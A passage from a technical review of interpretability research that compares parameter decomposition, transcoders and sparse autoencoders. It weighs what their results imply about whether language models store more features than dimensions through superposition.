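The early work on APD tested it on the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which are known to have superposition. APD recovered five parts from a rank-two matrix in a network with five features in two dimensions, and 40 parts in a network with 40 features in ten dimensions. The average cosine similarity between the true directions and the closest recovered ones was above 0.99 in both cases, although the two-dimensional case was fragile and needed a special adjustment. Parameter decomposition can therefore find more parts than a matrix's rank when superposition is present, at least in very small networks.

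Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. APD found a part for each function, though some parts also contained pieces of a second function. The researchers suspect that this network relies less on sparse inputs than superposition normally does, so they call its behavior "compressed computation".

### Why narrow parts fail the removal test

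A small example shows why the test penalizes splitting one mechanism into many narrow parts. Suppose a matrix W copies a two-dimensional activation, so W is the identity, and every activation lies along one of four lines, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. A horizontal part and a vertical part are enough to reproduce W. Activations on the axes need one part and those on the diagonals need both, so each activation needs 1.5 parts on average if all four lines are equally common.

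A decomposition could reduce this average to 1 by giving each line its own part, rₖrₖᵀ, where rₖ is a unit vector along the line. For x = (1, 0), the 0-degree part alone returns (1, 0), and each of the other parts likewise returns inputs on its own line unchanged. This split would look perfect if researchers always removed all the unimportant parts together.

It fails when some of the unimportant parts stay:

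- Keeping the 45-degree part as well gives (1.5, 0.5).
- Keeping all four parts gives (2, 0), because they sum to twice the identity.
- Keeping the 0-degree part and Δ gives (0, 0), because Δ is now minus the identity and should also be removable.

Halving the four parts would make them sum to W, but then every activation would need three of them. The original horizontal and vertical parts pass the test, because a part that an activation doesn't need contributes exactly zero.

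Random strengths would already reveal the narrow parts here, with a typical error of 0.41 for an activation of length 1, compared with 1 for the worst combination. In a language model with thousands of parts, random strengths can easily miss the worst combinations, so VPD searches for them.

The choice of test also matters in practice. After "< u , v", the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. They found 14 parts that preserved this prediction when they removed all the others. The same 14 failed completely when an optimizer could choose which of the others to keep. For the closely related prediction of ">" right after "u", a set selected to withstand such a search contained 162 parts. A small set of parts found by removing all the others at once can therefore leave out much of the computation.

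### VPD against transcoders

The model has four layers, 67 million parameters and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. At the end of training, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. Each token needed 205 of them on average.

This description of the model is approximate. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after using about 12% of its training compute.

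For the comparison with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the increase in loss. They tested both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. There is no obvious way to equate a part of a matrix with a latent, so they counted active units in three ways:

- per module, which means per weight matrix for VPD and per encoder for transcoders;
- per reconstructed MLP output, which allows for VPD's two matrices in each MLP and for cross-layer latents that affect several layers;
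- by the total number of parameters in the active units. A part of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 parameters, while an ordinary transcoder latent has about 1,536.

VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at a given level of sparsity, under all three counts. But VPD was trained to preserve the model's predictions, which is close to what the test measures, whereas the transcoders were trained to reproduce MLP outputs.

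The researchers therefore retrained the transcoders to preserve the predictions too. In one condition, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In another, it received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders. In a third, the researchers replaced one MLP at a time. The table gives the increase in loss for ordinary transcoders and for VPD.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested under other conditions |
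|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer leads consistently in this comparison, because the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for. They do much worse when the conditions change. A transcoder that computed what the MLP computes would do well in every condition, so these transcoders must have learned partly to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. VPD's stability is therefore more relevant to the recovery claim than the best score in any one column.

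To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD parts scored about as well as transcoders with the usual training objective, and better than transcoders trained to preserve predictions. VPD did this well only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, because including them lowered its score considerably. Ignoring them seems reasonable, since dropping those weak parts raised the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

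VPD did less well when used to edit the model. The researchers edited a part that is active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them with "o", as in a surprised face. A LoRA update trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers chose this behavior because the model seemed to have a few parts specific to it, so a typical edit would probably be harder.

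### Live parts as capacity grows

A wider SAE or transcoder usually has more live latents, but when Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times as many parts as in their main decomposition, the number of live parts stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed either. They report that the number of live parts also stayed steady as the total grew in every other model they decomposed, including toy networks with known mechanisms. The number of live transcoder latents, in contrast, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

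These live counts are lower than the 9,972 in the main decomposition, perhaps because the threshold for activity is stricter or because the comparison with transcoders covers only the MLPs. The difference does not affect the trend, but the absolute number depends on how one counts.

The researchers also compared directions between small and large versions of each method, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. For ordinary transcoders, 57% of the latents in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one, as one would expect if the larger dictionary had split them. Only 2.7% of VPD's parts had more than one match.

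The 2.7% is weak evidence against splitting, because VPD's directions vary a lot between runs anyway. The table shows the average similarity between each direction and its closest match in a run with a different random seed.

| Directions | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |
| Transcoder, usual objective | 0.81 |
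| Transcoder trained to preserve predictions | 0.44 |

If many VPD parts have no match above 0.5 in another run, few can have two such matches. The steady number of live parts is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

The low similarities are a problem for the recovery claim, although training to preserve predictions also made transcoders less consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the number of parts could be informative even if no single set of directions is the network's own.

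### Longer searches for damaging combinations

The removal test holds only for moderately damaging combinations of strengths for the unimportant parts. Bushnaq and colleagues gave an optimizer more and more steps to find combinations that would change the model's predictions.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
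| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. After 160 steps the altered model is therefore much worse than uniform guessing, even though every part the decomposition marks as important is still intact.

The researchers would like more robustness but argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In superposition, parts overlap, so those an input does not need still contribute a little interference. Suppose 100 such parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.1 or −0.1, but an optimizer that removes only the negative contributions can raise it to about 0.5. The decomposition then fails the test even if it has correctly identified every part.

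To make this kind of fine-tuning harder, the search in the table must use the same strengths for all the texts in a batch. The researchers do not know how much robustness a good decomposition should have. This uncertainty affects the live count, because a test that penalizes narrow, redundant parts may also make VPD less likely to separate parts that really overlap.

### Live parts and rank

Counts are available for each of the four matrices in the second layer's attention block. Each matrix is 768 by 768, so its rank can be at most 768.

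| Matrix | Live parts |
|---|---|
| Query | 15 |
| Key | 48 |
| Value | 226 |
| Output | 97 |

The layer has 848 live parts in total, which leaves 462 for its two MLP matrices together. Every matrix in the layer therefore has fewer live parts than its maximum rank. The rest of each matrix goes into parts that VPD almost never marks as important.

The other layers have 3,709, 1,943 and 3,472 live parts. A layer would have 4,608 if each of its six matrices had as many parts as its maximum rank of 768, so the average matrix in these layers is also below that maximum. An individual MLP matrix in the first or last layer could still exceed it.

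In the example with three features in a plane, superposition appeared as a matrix with more separately used parts than its rank. The second layer shows no sign of this. If its part counts are accurate, they are evidence against the idea that each of its matrices uses thousands of overlapping directions. But the researchers suspect that the decomposition of this layer is faulty, partly because its MLP parts interact unusually often.

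A single part may also serve several features. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network that fits 64 circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, and the eight rank-one matrices in a group sum to another rank-one matrix. VPD could describe the whole group with one part, which would hide the superposition. The penalty on frequent importance is meant to prevent this by being larger for one common part than for several rare ones, but it may not always be strong enough.

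Superposition in the residual stream also may not show up in any single matrix, because many matrices read from the same stream. The model has 9,972 live parts, 13 times the stream's 768 dimensions. This does not prove superposition, since a key part and a value part may read the same feature, and some parts read from neurons or attention outputs instead of the stream. A better count would include only the distinct directions that later matrices read from the stream at one point.

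### A transcoder as a parameter decomposition

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, show that a transcoder can be written in the same form as a parameter decomposition. They apply it to a single weight matrix instead of a whole MLP, with v as a latent's encoder direction and u as its decoder direction. A part counts as important when v · x is positive. The important parts then add up to

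ReLU(v₁ · x)u₁ + ReLU(v₂ · x)u₂ + … + ReLU(v_C · x)u_C,

which is the output of a transcoder without its bias terms.

But these parts need not sum to the original matrix or pass the removal test. In the earlier example of a rotation R, a transcoder could reproduce Rx with pairs of latents whose encoder directions are eᵢ and −eᵢ. Both latents in a pair have the same weight matrix, (Reᵢ)eᵢᵀ, so the parts sum to 2R. Only one latent in each pair is active on any input, and keeping the inactive latents' matrices too would double the output. A transcoder is therefore a parameter decomposition only under a looser definition, without the requirement that penalizes splitting.

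Cao and colleagues then developed a more flexible version, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). An encoder like an SAE's uses the residual stream to determine which parts are important, and the same code must also reconstruct the stream. ASPD learns to reproduce the matrix's output, so the training signal does not have to pass through the rest of the model. This makes ASPD easier to use on large models.

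The comparison covered one matrix in each of three models, using two billion training tokens. The table shows how often a language model found the odd passage out, where chance is 0.20. The third row is a transcoder that was also tested during training with random combinations of unimportant parts.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
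| Transcoder with random removals | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models. In another test, the researchers deleted the parts most closely tied to a chosen SAE feature in Qwen-3-8B and measured how concentrated the resulting change was on that feature. Compared with deleting random parts, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated for ASPD, 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD.

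The comparison may understate what VPD can do. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on about 13 billion tokens, over six times as many as in this comparison. They also say the weight of the sparsity penalty is one of the settings that most often need tuning, whereas Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three models. But adjusting the penalty automatically during training did not help. VPD evidently does not scale without further work, though better tuning might improve it.

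Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to a whole model, decomposing all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. In the name-completion task, they found parts that matched known steps, such as detecting a repeated name. In one attention head that helps the model avoid the repeated name, removing a single pair of query and key parts greatly weakened the head's usual attention pattern.

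The number of parts is not evidence of superposition, because the researchers set it before training, giving each matrix 6,144 parts, eight times its maximum rank. They left out the removal test because it made the transcoder worse and had mixed effects on VPD. They acknowledge that the test prevents splitting by design, so without it ASPD can divide one mechanism among many narrow parts, as a wide SAE can.

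## What each account of representation predicts for these comparisons

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has, so a large number of latents cannot show by itself that a network uses superposition. A better test needs a definition of superposition that a result could contradict. It also has to distinguish superposition from rival accounts, because many of the results so far would be about as likely if the network had no more features than dimensions.

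### A testable definition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, start from the usual form x = a₁f₁ + … + aₘfₘ. On their definition, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, so that fᵢ · fⱼ is not zero.
2. A single decoder reads every feature's strength from x with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

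R² is explained variance for one feature. The tolerance ε is a number that the researcher fixes in advance.

Two features in a space of thousands of dimensions can meet both conditions just by overlapping slightly. Shi and colleagues therefore add the packing degree, the largest number of features that meet the conditions together, divided by the number of dimensions. A packing degree above 1 means the network stores more readable features than it has dimensions. The value depends on the decoder. When two rare features share one dimension, the packing degree is 2 for a decoder with a ReLU, but a purely linear decoder gives 0 at any tolerance below ½.

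Shi and colleagues also define the benefit of superposition as how much it reduces error compared with the best set of perpendicular directions in the same space. If each of the two features is present 1% of the time, the overlapping code has a total squared error of 0.0002, compared with 0.0099 for storing one feature exactly and guessing the average for the other.

Neither condition requires the network to use the features, or even to have learned anything. An untrained Pythia-6.9B has about 50,000 random token embeddings in 4,096 dimensions. No two are likely to have a cosine similarity much above 0.1, so a decoder can identify the current token by finding the one embedding whose similarity to the activation exceeds ½. If each token counts as a feature, the untrained network has a packing degree of about 12. The superposition claim is only interesting if it also requires the network to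 use these features separately in its computation.

### How many features a linear readout can support

A neuron in the next layer takes a single weighted sum of the activation before applying its nonlinear function, so the features it can use depend on what a weighted sum can pick out. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions are needed to recover features this way. They assume m features, with at most k active at once and strengths between −1 and 1, and require every recovered strength to be within ε of the true one for every possible combination.

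For a fixed ε, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. A nonlinear solver that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about k log(m/k). The k² comes from interference between features. If k other features are active, each may disturb a reading by at most ε/k to keep the total error within ε. Random directions in n dimensions overlap by about 1/√n, so n has to grow with k². But n grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features, so for a fixed k the network can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions.

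Their construction with random directions guarantees correct readings for up to three active features when the model has a million features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B and the error limit is ½. Guaranteeing correct readings for 50 active features would take about 550,000 dimensions.

The guarantee covers the worst combination of active features, but a typical combination is much easier to read out. When 50 features are active at strength 1, the interference along any other direction is usually about 0.15. A readout with a threshold of ½ would then detect nearly all 50, along with about 340 false positives among the million features, or about 34 if there were 100,000 features. How much superposition a network can use therefore depends on how sparse its features are and how many false positives its later layers can tolerate.

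Garg and colleagues also proved that adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout does not substantially reduce the number of dimensions needed. An SAE's encoder has exactly this form, so the same limit applies to it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on artificial activations with 3,072 features, about 60 active at a time, in 768 dimensions. A ReLU SAE learned almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The correlation between its latents' strengths and the true strengths was 0.83, and it rose to 0.98 when a solver recomputed the strengths with the same dictionary.

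The number of features that can be recovered depends as much on the measure of accuracy as on the decoder. If the features are uncorrelated, the R² values of any linear decoder add up to at most n, because the decoder works from only n numbers. At most 1.11n such features can therefore have an R² of 0.9 or more. The exponential result is consistent with this limit because it bounds the absolute error instead. A feature that is on for 0.1% of tokens at strength 1 has a variance of about 0.001. If the interference is 0.15, a probe can still distinguish on from off, but the square of the interference is about 22 times the feature's variance. A probe scored by classification accuracy may therefore succeed on many more features than one scored by R².

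The direction used to read a feature may also differ from the one used to write it. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the writing directions are nearly parallel, yet every feature remains readable because its reading direction does not pick up the other features. Such arrangements require long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each feature's reading and writing directions nearly coincide, and the directions of different features are nearly perpendicular.

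### Perpendicular features

The simplest rival is the case of rotated perpendicular features, with at most n of them and no interference.

An SAE trained on such a network can still have many more interpretable latents than there are dimensions. Suppose the network has features for four languages and five topics, and every text has one of each. Nine directions are enough to represent these features, with two active for each text. An SAE with room for 20 latents can instead learn one for each combination, such as "French legal text", and activate only one per text. The sparsity penalty favors this solution, and each latent would get a good description. An SAE with more interpretable latents can therefore be a less accurate account of how the network represents information.

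### Features with several dimensions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some features need more than one direction. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, they are two features. Dog breed splits into separate yes-or-no features because a dog usually has only one breed. A circle does not split in either way, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position and both are usually nonzero.

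The researchers looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 they found that the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each form a circle, in order. These three groups were among the 28 most irreducible of the 1,000 groups.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles like these in calendar arithmetic. Mistral correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 equivalent prompts about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, positions between the days are also meaningful, and "very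 early on Tuesday" is shifted toward Monday.

An SAE is trained to keep few latents active. If a network represents the days of the week as a circle, two latents could span the circle's plane, but both would often have to be active. With seven latents, one for each day, only one needs to be active at a time. The dictionary then has seven directions in that plane, although the network has a single two-dimensional feature.

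Features of this kind break the rule of one direction per feature, but they conflict with superposition only if the dimensions of all the features add up to n or less. Engels and colleagues instead assume that a network has many more of these features than dimensions, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. They found few interpretable examples, and do not know whether others are rare or their method missed them.

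### Geometry from correlated features

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objects more broadly that the standard account doesn't explain how features are arranged. The days lie around the circle in the right order, and maps of SAE latents place related meanings close together. In the standard account, where each feature's direction lies hardly matters, as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular or their overlaps reflect simple correlations. A list of features and the texts that activate them omits the arrangement, which later layers may use. The essay also suggests that researchers may have noticed circles mainly because two-dimensional shapes are easy to see, and that more complicated shapes may be common.

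Prieto and colleagues offer a reply, at least for the months. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each block of Wikipedia text, and trained a small autoencoder with a ReLU to compress each of these lists into 1,000 numbers. Every word is a yes-or-no feature with one direction, yet the 12 months formed a circle in calendar order. This happened because January appears with February and December more often than with August in the text. PCA on the word lists alone gives the same circle.

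In this experiment, interference can help. When "December" and "Christmas" appear together, the overlap between their directions strengthens the reading of "Christmas". If all the months appear, their contributions nearly cancel. The word "Beatles" and the band members' surnames were readable in context, with an R² above 0.5, but hardly at all when the experimenters switched on only one of the words, so the network was partly inferring them from the words that appeared with them.

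A purely linear decoder read the months with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. It depends on the correlations between features, because a linear decoder's total R² cannot exceed n when the features are uncorrelated. In a version of their small autoencoder with 800 dimensions, trained on realistic data, they counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 that needed a nonlinear decoder, or nearly six readable words per dimension. The threshold for counting a word appears to be an R² of 0.5.

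Geometry shaped by correlations is therefore compatible with superposition, but it makes features harder to count. A group of words that varies along only a few principal components can be described either as a few underlying variables without superposition or as many correlated features in superposition. Under the second description, even PCA can produce superposition.

Circles can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as on a clock face, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any other two. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it stored their sines and cosines to do the calculation. Another network learned the relative positions of pairs of US cities and stored each city's coordinates. Keeping only the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing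 them lowered it to 22%. Both networks store a few numerical values, which happen to form a circle or a map when plotted.

The two explanations differ on where the order comes from. If the order matches how often the items appear together, correlations may be enough to explain it. If the order appears without such a pattern and the network fails when the values are removed, the network is probably storing the values themselves. Both explanations may apply to months and days in language models. Editing the circle changes Mistral's arithmetic, which suggests a stored value. GPT-2 also has the circles but answers only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so its circles may come mostly from word correlations.

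### Dictionaries that reflect the text

Apollo Research also describes how an SAE might succeed without finding any of the network's own units. Its example is a space in which the distance between two sentences matches the difference in their meaning. Sentences about boats form one cluster and sentences about blue things form another, with sentences about blue boats close to both. A method that resembles clustering would find "boat" and "blue" because the world contains many boats and many blue things, even if the space is not a sum of those two directions. The method would give similar results on any good representation of the text.

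This account explains why SAEs on untrained networks have latents with good descriptions. It explains the chess results less well, because an SAE on a network with random weights recovered almost nothing about the board from the same lists of moves. A representation can preserve the clusters in its text and also contain features that the network computes, so the account may be right about some latents and wrong about others.

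### Predictions and outcomes

The table shows what each account predicts for five results from the comparisons. Correlated features belong in the "superposition" column when they outnumber the dimensions they occupy. The column for features with several dimensions covers the case where those features' dimensions add up to n or less.

| Outcome | Superposition | Perpendicular features | Features with several dimensions | Dictionaries that reflect the text |
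|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA ties with SAEs at detection | Possible if the test covers few concepts | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Linear probes beat SAE probes | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Random controls tie with trained SAEs | Only on lenient tests | Only on lenient tests | Only on lenient tests | Expected for untrained networks |
| Live parts of the weights level off | Expected, above the rank of some matrices | Expected, at or below the rank | Expected, at or below the rank | No clear prediction |
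| More than n directions recur across seeds | Expected | Possible, as common combinations | Possible, as several latents per feature | Expected, even in untrained networks |

Researchers have observed all five outcomes in some form. ICA tied with SAEs on 35 concepts, which is far too few to use up n directions. Random controls came close to SAEs on tests that depend only on when latents fire, but mostly did worse on reconstruction and on editing in the layer where editing was informative. The number of live parts leveled off, and in the one layer with a count for each matrix, that number stayed below the rank.

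Only the last two rows come close to separating superposition from perpendicular features, and both depend on the number of features found. In a 2,000-dimensional space, a count that levels off at 500 is consistent with perpendicular features, but one that levels off at 5,000 is too high for them all to be perpendicular.

### Why a probe's win barely changes the odds

How much a result should change a belief depends on how likely the result is under each account. For superposition (S) and perpendicular features (P), the rule is

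odds after = odds before × P(result | S) / P(result | P).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation, and the starting odds are even. The "strict test" is a search for more than n directions that pass every check in the next part of the discussion.

| Result | Probability if S | Probability if P | Likelihood ratio | Probability of S afterward |
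|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes beat SAE probes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| The strict test succeeds | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 95% |
| The strict test fails | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 38% |

The probe's win lowers the probability of superposition by about one percentage point. A probe learns from labels and can use the whole activation, so it should usually win under either account. The exact probabilities of a probe win hardly matter as long as they are close under the two accounts.

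Testing more datasets does not fix this. Applying the ratio once for each of the 113 datasets in the probing study would reduce the odds to about 1 in 450, but that would treat the datasets as independent evidence. They share a network, an SAE and a way of training probes, so if the probe has an advantage for reasons unrelated to superposition, it has the same advantage on every dataset.

The last row shows why a failed search would also be weaker evidence than a successful one. SAEs miss many features even in artificial data with known superposition, so a strict test could easily fail when the superposition claim is true.

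### What would favor superposition

Strong evidence would be a set of more than n directions that meets four requirements:

- It reconstructs new activations better than the best complete basis, meaning the best set of only n directions, at the same cost.
- The directions recur across random seeds and dictionary sizes.
- Each direction has its own causal effect on the network.
- The result disappears in random controls.

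No single requirement is enough. For example, common combinations of perpendicular features can meet the first two, and directions that reflect the text can meet the second.

#### A fair comparison with a complete basis

The complete basis should suit sparse data, as ICA's does, and be free to use different components for different activations. SAEs have beaten PCA in such a comparison, but the comparison with ICA is still missing.

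Comparing methods at the same number of active parts is not quite fair either, because specifying which latents are active takes more information in a larger dictionary. Choosing 50 latents from 16,384 takes about 486 bits, while choosing 50 components from a basis of 2,304 takes about 344. If each strength takes another 6 bits, the basis could use about 12 more components for the same total. A dictionary that does better only because it stores common combinations would lose some of its advantage under this count.

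#### Recurrence across random seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reported the 30% overlap between seeds mentioned earlier, for SAEs trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

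A 30% overlap is a poor result for the recovery claim, but the superposition claim also depends on the number of shared latents. The dictionaries had about 131,000 latents, so about 39,000 were shared, more than nine times the 4,096 dimensions of the MLP's output.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent recurred across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted a latent as present in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. On average, about 12,300 of a run's latents have a match in another run, which is 16 times the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The closest of 16,384 random directions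 in that space would typically have a similarity of about 0.15, so chance cannot explain these matches.

The stable latents also matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a number of them harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable latents. They removed more of the unstable ones because those fire less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

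Unstable latents are not necessarily noise. The unstable directions in different runs tended to lie in the same subspace, which suggests that each run describes that subspace with a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where SAEs found the subspace containing the true features but not the features themselves. We would expect this result if features had several dimensions, but it also occurs with ordinary one-dimensional features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, as in the artificial data.

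Recurrence depends on how much data the SAEs are trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activations of Gemma-2-2B. They required both the encoder and decoder directions to match.

| Training activations | BatchTopK latents matched | ReLU latents matched |
|---|---|---|
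| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction came close to matching the full SAE's long before the directions did. A low rate of recurrence may therefore mean only that training stopped too early, even when reconstruction is good.

#### Recurrence across dictionary sizes

Choi and colleagues obtained more consistent directions by replacing the SAE's encoder with a solver that finds a sparse code for each activation separately. They also penalized pairs of very similar directions that are active together, because the method otherwise learned thousands of near-duplicates. In artificial data, dictionaries that agreed better across seeds were usually closer to the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports treating directions that recur across seeds as more likely to be correct when the ground truth is unknown, but every feature in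 that data had a single direction.

On CLIP, a model that links images and text, the new method found about 9,000 directions that recurred across three seeds, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. Both numbers are far above the model's 768 dimensions, but the gap shows that the count still depends on the method. Like other strong solvers, the new method may also find features that the network cannot read.

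The count also depends on dictionary size. With 3,072 entries, the new method learned one direction for golden retrievers. With 12,288 entries, it learned six related directions for details such as fur, tails and puppies, each with a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 to the original. The ReLU SAE kept almost the same retriever direction at both sizes. The new method's directions were more consistent across seeds overall than the ReLU SAE's, but in this example they were less consistent across sizes. If the number of recurring directions keeps rising with dictionary size, it measures how finely the method divides the data, and there may be no fixed number of features to find.

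#### Separate causal effects

Showing that more than n directions have separate effects requires more than one text. If we make a small change to a single activation by adding fᵢ, the output changes by Jfᵢ, where J is the matrix that maps small changes in the activation to changes in the output. J has only n columns, so at most n of these effects can be independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those. If features are in superposition, removing one should have its own predictable effect on texts where it is active and almost no effect on other texts.

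Existing experiments fall well short of this. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents in groups. Their results show that the stable latents matter as a group, but not that each has its own role. Steering studies have tested fewer directions than a layer has dimensions. Parameter decomposition comes closer, but its counts combine different matrices and layers.

The experiment would also have to exclude latents that only combine other features. If removing the "French legal text" latent has the same effect as removing "French" and "legal" together on the texts where it fires, the latent is not an additional feature. More than n directions would have to remain after these exclusions.

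#### Random controls

Random dictionaries are as overcomplete as trained ones, so an SAE's lead over them does not show that more than n directions are necessary.

An untrained network that receives the same text is the informative control for recurrence. SAEs trained with different seeds could easily agree on that network's token embeddings, which already outnumber its dimensions. The number of recurring directions in a trained network would therefore mean more if it were well above the number in an untrained one. Latents for phrases and grammatical roles, which Gerasimov and colleagues found more often among the stable latents, are better candidates for learned features than latents for single tokens.

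### What would count against superposition

A complete basis that matched the best overcomplete dictionary, given the same resources, would be strong evidence against superposition if the comparison used new text and included rare features. ICA's tie with SAEs does not meet this standard because it tests only how well they detect common concepts.

Another piece of evidence against superposition would be the number of recurring directions levelling off at or below n as dictionaries and training data grew. The method would first have to be shown to find more than n directions in artificial data with known superposition. The 2025 and 2026 counts support superposition instead, since they exceed n by thousands of recurring directions. A critic could still explain the extra directions as combinations, as several latents for one feature, or as patterns in the text. The counts would no longer support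 superposition if the extra directions had no effects beyond those of a smaller set, or were equally common in untrained networks.

In one layer, parameter decomposition found fewer live parts in each attention matrix than the matrix's maximum rank. This is the most direct observation against superposition, but the decomposition of that layer may be faulty. If better decompositions still found fewer parts than the rank, including in networks where the method could recover known superposition of the same kind, that would be evidence against superposition within those matrices. Superposition in the residual stream would need a separate test.
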